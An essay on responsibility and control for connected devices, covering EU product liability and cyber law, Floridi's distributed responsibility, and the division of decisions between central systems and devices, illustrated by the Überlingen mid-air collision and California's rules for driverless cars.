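In December 2025, Amazon's doorbell company, Ring, introduced a feature called Familiar Faces in the United States. Owners can name their regular visitors and then receive alerts that identify who has arrived. To find a match, the software has to analyse the faces of other people who come to the door, such as couriers. The feature is off until an owner turns it on, but couriers cannot opt out of having their faces analysed.

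Amazon did not offer the feature in Illinois, Texas or the city of Portland, Oregon, which restrict the use of biometric data. One operator can therefore apply different norms in different places, and a legislature can protect bystanders who have no contract with the company. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in 2014 that a home camera which films the public street is not exempt from data protection law as a purely household activity. This gives passers-by some rights over the recording, but to use them they have to notice the camera and find out who runs it.

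Consent works even less well for physical risks. The people on the stairs have no chance to consent before the fire door lets in smoke, and a pedestrian cannot decline to share a road with a driverless car. They need protection from rules that already apply when they encounter the device.

### Devices that outlast their support

On 25 October 2025, Google ended support for its first two generations of Nest thermostats, the oldest of which dated from 2011. Owners could still turn the dial and keep their heating schedules, but they could no longer control the thermostat from a phone or get security updates. They lost fairly little because the thermostat could work without the remote service, whereas a lock that opened only by phone would have become useless.

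Buyers can seldom find out in advance when support for a device will end. The US Federal Trade Commission's *Smart Device Makers' Failure to Provide Updates May Leave You Smarting* (2024) covers 184 products, including door locks, smoke detectors and blood glucose monitors. Staff spent up to three minutes on each product's web page and up to three more on a Google search. They found neither a support period nor an end date on 163 of the pages (88.6%). They found this information through Google for 43 of those products, but not for the other 120 (65% of the total).

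Even a published support period could be wrong. Two product pages advertised "lifetime" support, but the makers' support pages gave an end date of 2028 for one device and showed that security updates for the other had stopped in 2021. For a third product, Google's AI summary gave the battery life, three to six months, as the support period.

The survey measured how hard the information is to find, not how long support usually lasts. Staff did not open manuals or warranties, which may have contained some of the missing dates. Most of the products came from lists of tested or recommended devices, so cheaper, obscure brands could be worse at disclosing support periods. The staff argued that failing to disclose how long support lasts might breach existing laws on warranties and deceptive practices, but their paper created no new duty.

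### The policies that Berman and Cerf wanted

In *Social and Ethical Behavior in the Internet of Things*, a column for Communications of the ACM, Berman and Cerf (2017) argued that governments and companies should settle such matters before the technology matured. They wrote a few months after an attacker used millions of infected devices to overwhelm Dyn, a company that ran part of the internet's address system. They thought better security was necessary but not enough, and called for explicit policies on privacy, accountability and ethical use.

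On privacy, Berman and Cerf ask who should control, see and use the information that devices collect. A medical monitor's readings might help health officials track an epidemic, but an employer might also want them when deciding whether to hire the wearer. Berman and Cerf discuss a right to opt out or delete one's data, but caution that one person may be unable to control all the data that surrounding devices generate, and that too many opt-outs could make the data less useful to everyone. How much this second problem matters depends on the service. The Colorado thermostat scheme could have worked with some exemptions, but a map of blocked fire exits could be dangerous if it left out one exit in twenty.

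They ask who is accountable, and to whom, when a device fails, is hacked or has unintended effects. They expected this question to get harder as machines took over decisions from people. On ethical use, they point out that the same camera can help an old person stay at home or expose private behaviour to an intruder. They also ask whose ethics a device should follow if designers build "artificial ethics" into it.

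The column lists areas that need law but proposes no rules, so it can't show that any particular policy would work. Its argument about timing has held up better. The European laws described below came after billions of devices were in use, and most of their duties don't apply retroactively to those devices. Berman and Cerf also warned against introducing restrictive policy too early, but they didn't explain how to tell when the time is right.

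### Harm from acts that are each harmless

Accountability is hardest to assign when nobody has done anything wrong. *Faultless responsibility* (Floridi, 2016) defines a distributed moral action as a good or evil result of interactions that are themselves morally neutral, meaning that each has either no moral weight or too little to matter. The agents may be people, programs or groups that combine both.

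Floridi thinks ethics has neglected harms that people cause together without meaning to, because it concentrates on intention. If Alice means to do one thing, Bob means to do another, and the two acts together cause a disaster, it doesn't follow that they meant to cause it. Under an ethics that judges only intended acts, nobody is then responsible for the disaster. Floridi proposes starting with the person or environment affected and asking whether they are better or worse off, which can be judged without knowing what anyone intended.

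His method borrows an idea from neural networks, in which a program works backwards from an error to adjust the connections that produced it. Investigators first identify the harm and then every agent that helped to cause it. They treat each agent as fully responsible by default, whatever it intended, unless it can show that it had no part in the interactions. Society then changes the agents' behaviour through laws, codes or incentives, and repeats the process until the result is acceptable.

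The comparison with neural networks is loose, because training normally adjusts each connection according to its effect on the error, whereas Floridi's default gives every agent the same, maximum responsibility. The legal model of strict liability is closer, because under it a person can be liable for damage without being careless or meaning any harm, as the keeper of a dangerous animal can be.

Two Dutch Supreme Court cases show how default responsibility can vary when several parties together break a rule. Dutch law lets two cyclists ride side by side, but not three. In 1948 the court held all three cyclists in such a row responsible, because any of them could easily have ended the violation. In 1931, when a fourth boat moored alongside three others where the law allowed only three, the court held only the fourth responsible, because the others would have found it much harder to move.

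### A cold flat and three companies

Suppose a landlord buys three products for a rented flat and links them. The motion sensor ignores small movements so that cats don't trigger it. The hub, from a second company, marks the flat as empty after 12 hours without reported movement. A third company's remote service turns the heating down to 8°C in flats marked as empty to save energy. One January, a tenant with a high fever lies almost still in bed for a day and a half. The flat goes cold and she develops hypothermia.

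Each rule is sensible by itself, and no company meant to harm the tenant. On Floridi's account, all three companies are fully responsible by default. The sensor is not, because he requires a responsible agent to be able to regulate its own actions and learn from the results, and a sensor with a fixed rule can't. The landlord also helped to cause the harm by linking the products. In a sense, the tenant did too by lying still, as did the electricity company by supplying the power. Floridi leaves a precise account of causation to later work, so his method needs a further rule about where to stop tracing causes.

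Full responsibility has a practical advantage over equal shares. Suppose the expected harm is €30 per flat and any one of three companies could prevent it for €20. A company that bears only a third of the harm, or €10, would lose money by paying for the fix alone, while one that answers for the whole €30 would save money. But with full responsibility, the three companies might all pay, spending €60 to prevent €30 of harm. They would do better to split the cost of one fix, at €6.67 each, which requires them to know about each other.

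The cheapest fix is probably for the remote service to set a minimum temperature of 16°C for every flat, which it could do in one update. The hub maker could also stop treating a lack of movement as proof that nobody is home. A sensor that cannot receive updates would need a visit or a replacement. The Dutch cases suggest that a company that can still update its product resembles the cyclists, who can easily correct the situation, while the maker of an old sensor is more like the owner of a boat already moored.

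### Whether it is fair to hold them responsible

One objection is that the sensor maker may not have known that the hub or the heating service existed. *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility* (Courtenage, 2023) sets out three widely used conditions for moral responsibility: people must control what they do, intend it, and know what will follow. If someone bumps into you and you spill coffee on a carpet, you are not usually responsible for the stain. The sensor maker controlled the sensor's design but did not intend or foresee a cold flat.

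Floridi accepts that the objection is reasonable. Some cases are tragic, he says, and it is unfair that people are responsible for something they could not have prevented. He draws on the legal philosopher Tony Honoré, who argued that people can be responsible for the outcomes of their acts even when those outcomes are due to bad luck. In other cases, Floridi replies, a public announcement can at least partly make up for the lack of intention. If everyone knows beforehand that the whole group will be held responsible for any harm, its members can restrain themselves and each other. The purpose is primarily to prevent harm and only secondarily to punish.

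The second part of the reply works well for cyclists, who know the rule and can watch a third rider approach, but less well for a company whose sensors may connect to hundreds of other products. The company can learn from an announcement that it will be responsible, but not which combination of products will cause the trouble. The reply would be stronger if makers had to test common combinations or share reports of near misses, because they would then have the knowledge they lack according to the objection.

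The first part concedes the point for tragic cases but leaves open how the unlucky company should be treated. It seems fair to ask the company to help with the repair but not to blame it, yet Floridi's definition of responsibility includes being open to blame or praise.

He also accepts that his scheme could make people too cautious. Companies might leave markets or refuse to connect to each other. He suggests insurance-like arrangements and incentives for taking reasonable risks. For connected devices, the sensor maker would probably let its sensors work only with its own hub and service. This would make combinations easier to test but concentrate control in one company.

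### Liability for as long as the maker can send updates

European law has moved part of the way towards Floridi's position. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), lets people claim compensation for injury, damaged property or destroyed personal data without proving that a company was careless. They still have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. The directive treats software as a product and covers any injured person, including a bystander.

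Under the 1985 rules, liability depended mainly on the product's condition when it went on sale. Under the new rules, a product remains within the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can send it updates, so the manufacturer cannot escape liability by showing that a defect appeared after the sale if the cause was an update, a connected service or the lack of an update needed for safety. An explanatory paragraph in the adopted text of the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) adds that a product could be defective if it fails to stay safe when it loses its internet connection. This could clearly apply to a fire door without a sensible fallback.

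Courts must also consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people are likely to connect. This could help the tenant in the cold flat, since a hub maker can foresee that motion sensors miss people who lie still. If several companies are liable, she can claim the full amount from any of them, and that company can then seek contributions from the others. If a court finds that each product was as safe as people could expect, nobody owes her anything under the directive, though all three would still be responsible under Floridi's method.

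Several other limits matter for connected devices:

- Merely making a connection possible, or recommending certain brands, does not make the hub maker answerable for a stranger's sensor.
- A company is not liable for a defect that results from obeying the law. The makers of Germany's solar inverters could probably have used this defence for the 50.2 hertz problem.
- Loss of privacy and discrimination do not count as damage, although people may have claims under other laws.
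- The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years for injuries that were slow to appear. A bad update to a 12-year-old lock may fall outside the directive unless it changes the lock enough to count as a substantial modification, which restarts the period.

The rules apply to products that reach the EU market from 9 December 2026. The original wording, "after 9 December", would have left products from that day under neither directive, and the EU corrected it in May 2026. Each member state must pass its own law by the December date. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), dated 3 November, reports that only Hungary and Croatia had finished, 12 countries had started and the other 13 had reported no significant progress. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that a month later Ireland had still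 not published a draft, although its government expected to meet the deadline. People generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company until national law includes it, so some early claimants may have to rely on the old rules.

The directive encourages makers to take more control of devices. A company that is liable for a missing update has a reason to install updates whether or not the owner wants them, and to discourage owners from altering the software. It could instead limit its liability by giving up its ability to send updates, which would leave owners with more control but make the device less secure.

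### Security support and reporting

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act makes it harder for makers to end support early. From 11 December 2027, they will have to handle security flaws in new connected products for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter, as Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements* explains. The duty also covers the maker's own remote service if the device needs it for one of its functions. Makers are supposed to set a longer period for products that people will use for more than five years. They will also have to state the end date of support at the time of purchase, information that FTC staff could not find on most product pages.

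Reporting duties began earlier, on 11 September 2026. A maker that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send a warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours, according to Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026). A final report is due within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. The reports go to a national response team and normally to the EU's cybersecurity agency, and makers must also warn affected users. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* notes that the duty covers products already on the market, and that national authorities enforce it. Those authorities may struggle to enforce it against unknown makers of cheap devices, such as some of the television boxes in BadBox 2.0.

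This law also gives makers more duties, and so more reason to stay connected to their products. In return, it gives owners some control over updates. Devices should install security updates automatically by default, but owners must have an easy way to opt out. Where technically possible, makers must send security fixes separately from updates that change what a device does. That would let a landlord accept a repair to the fire door without accepting a new smoke limit. The act exempts cars and medical devices, which have their own rules. It also covers only security, so Amazon would not have had to report its change to the Echo's privacy settings, which involved no attack.

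### Access to the data

Since 12 September 2025, the EU's Data Act has let people who use connected products obtain the data those products generate, or have it sent to someone else, such as an independent repairer. Products that reach the market after 12 September 2026 must be designed so that users can access this data, where that is relevant and technically feasible. Makers can refuse to share data in some cases to protect trade secrets or safety.

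Under this law, a user can be someone who owns, rents or leases the product. A tenant whose lease includes the heating controls may therefore qualify, but a guest or passer-by does not. The tenant in the cold flat could use the data to show that the hub had marked her home as empty, but her right to the hub's records would not let her change its 12-hour rule.

Because the three laws started at different times, the same model of lock can come with different protection depending on when that particular lock first reached the EU market:

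| Lock reaches the market in | Liability rules | Support under the Cyber Resilience Act | Reports of exploited flaws | Access to data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | 1985 directive | No required period | Yes | On request |
| January 2027 | Revised directive | No required period | Yes | Built into the design |
| January 2028 | Revised directive | At least five years, or expected life if shorter | Yes | Built into the design |

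A later change can bring an older lock under the newer rules. The law firm Jones Day says this about liability in Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, and Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers* reports a similar rule for security. Makers might therefore avoid large improvements to old devices, even ones that owners would welcome.

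None of the three laws settles whose command a device should follow. For the lock on the rented flat, they may require the maker to keep it secure and pay for injuries that a defect causes, and may let the tenant read its records. But they don't determine whose command should prevail if the landlord tells the lock to open and the tenant tells it to stay shut. They also don't give a visitor any say, or require the maker to ask anyone before sending a lawful update that changes whose command the lock follows.

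## Dividing control between the centre and the devices

A fire door must open or stay shut within seconds, whereas a landlord and a tenant can argue for weeks about whose command a lock should follow. A mixed design therefore settles as much as possible before a fire, with the centre setting the norm in advance and correcting mistakes afterwards. During the fire, the door's own controller decides whether to open it and requests help only if there is time.

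### A fire door under mixed control

The door needs some limits that no message can change. For example, its circuits might let the latch hold the door shut only while the door's own sensor detects smoke. An intruder who took over the hub could not then lock people in on an ordinary day. Software updates must not be able to change the limit, because the intruder could use one to remove it. This also makes the limit hard to correct. If the building later needs doors that lock against an armed attacker, a technician will have to visit each one, as happened with Germany's solar inverters. Designers should therefore keep such limits few and simple.

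The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a similar limit in driverless cars. A company must certify that its cars cannot drive themselves outside the conditions it has declared, such as certain kinds of road. In Hogan's example, this limit causes a problem when a police officer sends a car on a detour that leads to a freeway it may not use.

The fire authority then sends every door its norm, such as minimizing expected deaths, with a version number and an expiry date. Two doors on one staircase can compare version numbers to detect that they have different norms, and an investigator can later use the numbers to find out which norm each door applied. The expiry date limits how long a disconnected door can keep using an old norm, as with the short-lived instructions described earlier.

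Expiry dates can make all the doors switch to their fallback at the same time, if every norm expires at midnight on 31 December while the server is down. If the doors instead renew their norms weekly, on different days, and each renewal lasts 30 days, the server would have to be down for more than three weeks before any norm expired.

A central norm can leave room for local ones. In *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, a survey of software agents that run on language models, Zeng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) arrange values in nested levels. Universal values constrain those of nations and industries, which in turn constrain those of organizations. A hospital could likewise adjust the fire authority's norm for patients who cannot walk, within limits the authority sets. The survey leaves out individuals' values, but many conflicts in a home are between individuals.

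When a fire starts, the door applies the norm to its own readings and the latest count of people on the stairs. With the risks assumed earlier, it opens if there are five people there or fewer. But the count may be 40 seconds old, and if it was five and one more person has entered since, the door will open when the norm requires it to stay shut. A cautious designer could program the door not to rely on a count more than ten seconds old and to request a new one.

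If the door sends the centre a request and gets no answer by a deadline, it switches to its fallback. The deadline has to cover slow answers as well as lost connections. Waymo's cars apparently had no such deadline during the San Francisco blackout. The fallback can also cause harm. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* describes a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash when a car cannot continue its trip. A stopped car is unlikely to run anyone over, but it can block an ambulance.

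Afterwards, the door's record should show which version of the norm it used, its readings, what it chose and how long any wait lasted. The authority can then tell whether a sensor, a calculation or the norm was at fault. Records designed for one kind of failure can easily leave out the data needed to explain another. The recorder that California requires in driverless cars stores sensor data from the 30 seconds before a collision, so it would hold no data about a car that blocked a junction for five minutes without a collision.

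Companies must now also report "immobilizations", including how long the car was stopped and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) explains that a stop counts only if somebody has to retrieve the car or drive it away. By that definition, at most about 60 of the 1,593 long stops during the blackout would have counted. The requirement is still an improvement, because the state previously learned of such stops only from social media and the news.

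### When a device should ask for help

Asking makes sense when it prevents more harm than the wait causes. Suppose a device chooses wrongly with probability *p* and the centre with probability *q*. A wrong choice does harm *H*, each second of delay costs *c*, and the expected wait is *t* seconds. Acting alone has an expected cost of *pH*, and asking has an expected cost of *qH* + *ct*. The device should therefore ask when

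(*p* − *q*) × *H* > *c* × *t*

Suppose the device is wrong 5% of the time and the centre 1%, a mistake does 100 units of harm, and each second of delay does 1 unit. The left side is then 0.04 × 100 = 4, so asking the centre reduces the expected harm only if the answer comes in less than four seconds. If a mistake did ten times as much harm, the device could wait up to 40 seconds. If a mistake still did 100 units of harm but the device were wrong only 2% of the time, asking would bring no benefit if the answer took one second or more.

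The error rates have to fit the case at hand. A car that is right at 95% of junctions may be right only half the time when a person is directing traffic. With the same central error rate, it should then wait up to 49 seconds for the centre's answer. But even an accurate centre can't help if the car mistakes a difficult junction for an easy one, because the car won't consult it.

A policy based on ordinary days can fail badly in a citywide emergency. If answers normally take two seconds, each request prevents 4 units of harm but adds 2. In the queue calculated earlier for the blackout, the average car waits almost three minutes, so each request adds about 170 units and still prevents 4. The centre could reduce the damage by broadcasting its current waiting time, so that cars stop sending requests when the queue is long.

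Even with accurate waiting times, cars that consider only their own delay will ask too often. Suppose ten cars send requests at the same moment to one remote worker, who takes two seconds over each. The car at the front waits two seconds, so by its own calculation it should ask. But it also delays the nine cars behind it by two seconds each, so its request adds 20 units of delay in total. Every other car's request adds the same total, because a car further back waits longer but delays fewer others. Together the ten requests prevent 40 units of harm and cause 110 units of delay. With these figures, the group does best if only one or two cars ask. The worker could answer the car that is blocking the others and send the rest a general rule for dark signals.

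An emergency changes the other figures too. If a waiting car blocks an ambulance, each second of delay might do 20 units of harm, and asking the centre would be worthwhile only if the answer came within a fifth of a second. The device may also make more mistakes in an unfamiliar situation. If its error rate rose to 25% and delay still did 1 unit of harm a second, it would be worth waiting up to 24 seconds for the centre's answer.

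The rule also treats all harm as if it could be added up, so many small delays to passengers can outweigh an injury to a pedestrian. It distinguishes a mistake that someone can undo from one that kills only by the size of *H*. Giving the device a third choice besides acting and waiting partly addresses these problems. A car can pull over while it contacts the centre, which reduces the harm from delay and leaves its other options open, but a fire door has no equally safe position.

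Accountability may also be a reason to ask. People might want a person to decide whether a house reports a teenager to the police, even if that person makes as many mistakes as the software. Asking would then never be worthwhile under the formula, because *p* − *q* would be zero. A remote worker who spends two seconds on each case can hardly take responsibility for it, so a rule that requires human approval must also allow enough time for each decision. In the teenager's case, the parents' view of which choice is the mistake differs from the legal position, so nobody can measure the error rates without first choosing between them.

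### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner was flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 69 people on board, and a Boeing cargo plane with two pilots was flying from Bergamo to Brussels. Their paths crossed at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany, in airspace managed by a control centre in Zurich. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official German investigation, reconstructs what happened almost second by second.

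Both aircraft carried a collision-avoidance unit called TCAS, which works without help from the ground. The unit queries nearby aircraft by radio, measures their distance and direction, and receives their altitude. Every second it recalculates the time until closest approach. At that height, it issues a traffic warning when less than 48 seconds remain and an instruction to climb or descend when less than 35 seconds remain. The pilots then have to carry out the instruction by hand.

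Two TCAS units coordinate by radio so that one crew receives an instruction to climb and the other to descend. Near Überlingen, the Boeing was about 50 feet lower, so its crew got the instruction to descend, and the instructed paths did not cross. If both units pick the same direction, the one whose aircraft has the higher identification number switches. This tie-break is arbitrary, but it works because every unit uses the same rule.

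On the ground, one controller was running two workstations because his colleague had gone to rest, as controllers there had done on quiet nights for years with the management's knowledge. Maintenance work had disabled the visual collision alert on his screen, and nobody had told him. The work had also cut off the main telephone lines, and the backup was faulty. He spent much of the last five minutes before the collision on a delayed Airbus, repeatedly trying to phone its destination airport. A controller in Karlsruhe received an automatic alert about the two aircraft more than two minutes before they collided but could not get through to Zurich.

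| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | Both crews receive a traffic warning from their units |
| 43 | The controller starts to order the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | The units issue their instructions, "climb" in the Tupolev and "descend" in the Boeing |
| 34 | The Boeing's pilot begins to carry out the instruction |
| 29 | The controller repeats his order to the Tupolev |
| 22 | The Boeing's unit issues an instruction to descend faster |
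| 13 | The Boeing's crew report their descent, but the controller does not notice the message |
| 8 | The Tupolev's unit issues an instruction to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The controller's order therefore came before the units' instructions, and the Tupolev's crew had just begun to obey it when their unit gave the opposite instruction. "It says 'climb'," the copilot said. The pilot in command answered that the controller was guiding them down. The copilot, who had no official role on that flight, brought up the instruction again, but the others did not act on it. The controller also gave the wrong position for the Boeing, so the pilot in command looked for it on the right when it was on the left. Once the controller saw the Tupolev descending, he considered the problem solved and turned back to the Airbus. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

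The aircraft collided because the Tupolev's crew followed the controller while the Boeing's crew followed their unit. Either authority alone could have prevented the collision. If both crews had followed their units, the aircraft would have moved apart. If the Boeing had stayed level while the Tupolev obeyed the controller, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it.

TCAS can reverse its instructions when a crew does the opposite, but the designers set strict conditions for this so that frequent reversals would not destroy pilots' trust. One condition is that the aircraft are already more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. The Tupolev and the Boeing descended at nearly the same rate, less than 100 feet apart, so neither unit reversed its instruction. The controller could not correct the mistake either. The units had no automatic link to the ground, and his radar picture,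 which updated only every 12 seconds, first showed the Boeing's descent eight seconds before the collision.

Each crew could find support in its manual. The Boeing's operator told pilots never to manoeuvre against a TCAS instruction. The Tupolev's manual also prohibited this, but elsewhere it called the instruction a recommendation and described obeying controllers as one of the most important ways to avoid collisions. The rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air travel, left pilots free to use their best judgement. BFU lists these incomplete and partly contradictory rules among the causes, along with the night staffing in Zurich. Skyguide, the company that ran the Zurich centre, accepted the criticism of its training and safety management, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*.

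The investigators could reconstruct the units' behaviour only because one unit had stored data about the other. The crash destroyed the Boeing's unit, but with the manufacturer's help the investigators read the memory chip from the Tupolev's unit bit by bit and found altitudes that the Boeing had transmitted. Fire doors could likewise keep copies of their neighbours' messages, since the door that made the fatal decision may well be destroyed in the fire.

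### Settling precedence beforehand

Three months after the collision, BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow TCAS even if a controller gives the opposite order, unless doing so would be too dangerous. ICAO now agrees that TCAS comes first, according to Code7700's *DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, a page on a pilot's website.

The rule suits the information each side has. Minutes before a possible collision, the controller has the wider view and can keep aircraft apart so that TCAS never needs to intervene. In the last 35 seconds, the TCAS units have readings about a second old, whereas the Zurich controller's picture was up to 12 seconds old. Precedence therefore passes from the centre to the devices as a possible collision gets closer. A fire door could work the same way, with the hub free to direct it until smoke reaches the stairs.

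Rules of precedence also have to cover conflicts between devices. The Tupolev had a second system, which warned when the aircraft was too close to the ground, and the manual gave it priority over TCAS. The manual was clear about this rare conflict, but not about conflicts between TCAS and controllers.

A rule of precedence can fail if the party that must give way doesn't know the rule applies. ICAO already told controllers not to redirect an aircraft once its pilot had reported a TCAS manoeuvre. But the Boeing's crew could not report theirs until 23 seconds after the TCAS instruction, partly because the controller was using the radio channel, and the controller then missed the report. BFU recommended that TCAS send its instructions to controllers automatically. By the same reasoning, a door that overrides its hub should report this at once to the hub and the neighbouring doors.

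The comparison with ethical disagreement is limited because everyone involved near Überlingen wanted to keep the aircraft apart, so they could have accepted any clear rule, even one that always put the controller first. In the marijuana example, a rule about who prevails determines whether the parents or the law is overruled, and it can be unfair no matter how early it is written. Sending false altitudes through TCAS also brings no benefit, whereas a car owner might gain from exaggerating the number of passengers.

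But even people who disagree may have a reason to settle precedence. Suppose a person has to get through two doors to escape a fire. The first door follows a norm of rescue and opens, but the second follows a norm of protecting others and stays shut. Smoke spreads and the person is still trapped, which is worse by either norm than if both doors had followed the same one.

### Public orders to driverless fleets

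California gives emergency services precedence over the companies that run driverless cars. The state law, which FindLaw reproduces, lets dispatchers, police officers and other first responders send a company a message identifying an area, and the company must direct its cars within two minutes to leave or avoid that area. These provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements* (2026).

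The company has two minutes to send the direction, not to clear the cars from the area. At 50 km/h, a car can travel 1.7 kilometres in that time, so it could drive into the area before the direction reached it. A car that has lost its connection won't receive the direction, and if its fallback is to stop, it may stop in front of the firefighters. The law partly allows for this. If a car has controls that let someone on the spot move it, the company must give police and firefighters access to those controls and training in their use, so that they can override the car locally when central control fails.

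Each order must state how long it will last, and an official can extend it. An earlier draft of the rules, California DMV (2025), would have kept an area closed until the agency that closed it allowed traffic to resume, so an official who forgot about an order could have kept cars out of a street for days. Under the final version, forgetting to extend an order could let cars back in while the fire is still burning. This mistake is more dangerous but probably less likely, because the people at the scene would have every reason to remember.

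The law gives this power to many officials without ranking them. A fire dispatcher could order cars out of a neighbourhood while a police officer closes the only street that leads out of it. Each may have a good reason and not know about the other's order. A city could prevent such conflicts by sending all these orders through one office, but a busy office might add another delay.

The car can usually follow both the order and its own decisions. An order to leave an area determines where the car may go, while the car still decides when to brake for a child. Überlingen was different because the controller and the unit both gave instructions on whether the Tupolev should climb or descend.

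Enforcement depends partly on the companies. California DMV warns that a company whose cars violate an area closure may have its permit restricted or lose it. Under the old rules, the state could only suspend or revoke a permit. It can now also reduce a fleet or limit its hours, so it is more likely to respond to smaller failures. For traffic violations, a police officer leaves a notice in the car, and the company has 72 hours to pass it on to the state, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. The California State Assembly paper points out that the notices carry no specified penalty and that the police do not have to send the state a copy. A company that failed to pass one on might therefore escape detection.

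### Five devices compared

How much a device should decide alone depends on the time available, whether anyone can undo a mistake, how much the decision relies on information from elsewhere, and how much people disagree about values. The table gives a rough judgement for one typical decision by each device.

| Device and decision | Time available | Can someone undo a mistake? | Need for a wide view | Disagreement over values |
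|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car braking for a pedestrian | Under a second | No, if someone is hurt | Low | Low, except in rare dilemmas |
| Fire door opening into a stairwell | Seconds | The door can close again, but the smoke has spread | High | High |
| Thermostat during a power shortage | Minutes to hours | Usually, but not if a frail person falls ill | High | Moderate |
| Medical pump giving insulin | Minutes | Only partly, since nobody can take the insulin back out | Low | Low |
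| Camera sharing a recording | Hours or days | Not once other people have copies | Low | High |

Neither the pump nor the camera needs much information from elsewhere, but they need different control arrangements. The pump can calculate doses from the patient's own readings, up to a fixed maximum that no remote message can raise, while a doctor adjusts the other settings. The camera can wait for approval before it shares a recording, but it is hard to decide whose approval to seek because the owner, the person recorded and the police may disagree.

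For the thermostat, the medical opt-out discussed earlier would combine the electricity company's wide view with what each household knows. The fire door is the hardest case because its decision requires a wide view, must be made quickly and is morally disputed. It depends most on a norm that people have settled in advance and on a recent count from the hub.

A single device can also need different arrangements for different decisions. The car that brakes on its own has minutes to choose a route, and a central view of closed streets helps it do so. If the camera detects a fire, it has only seconds to raise the alarm, so it should not wait for its owner's permission.
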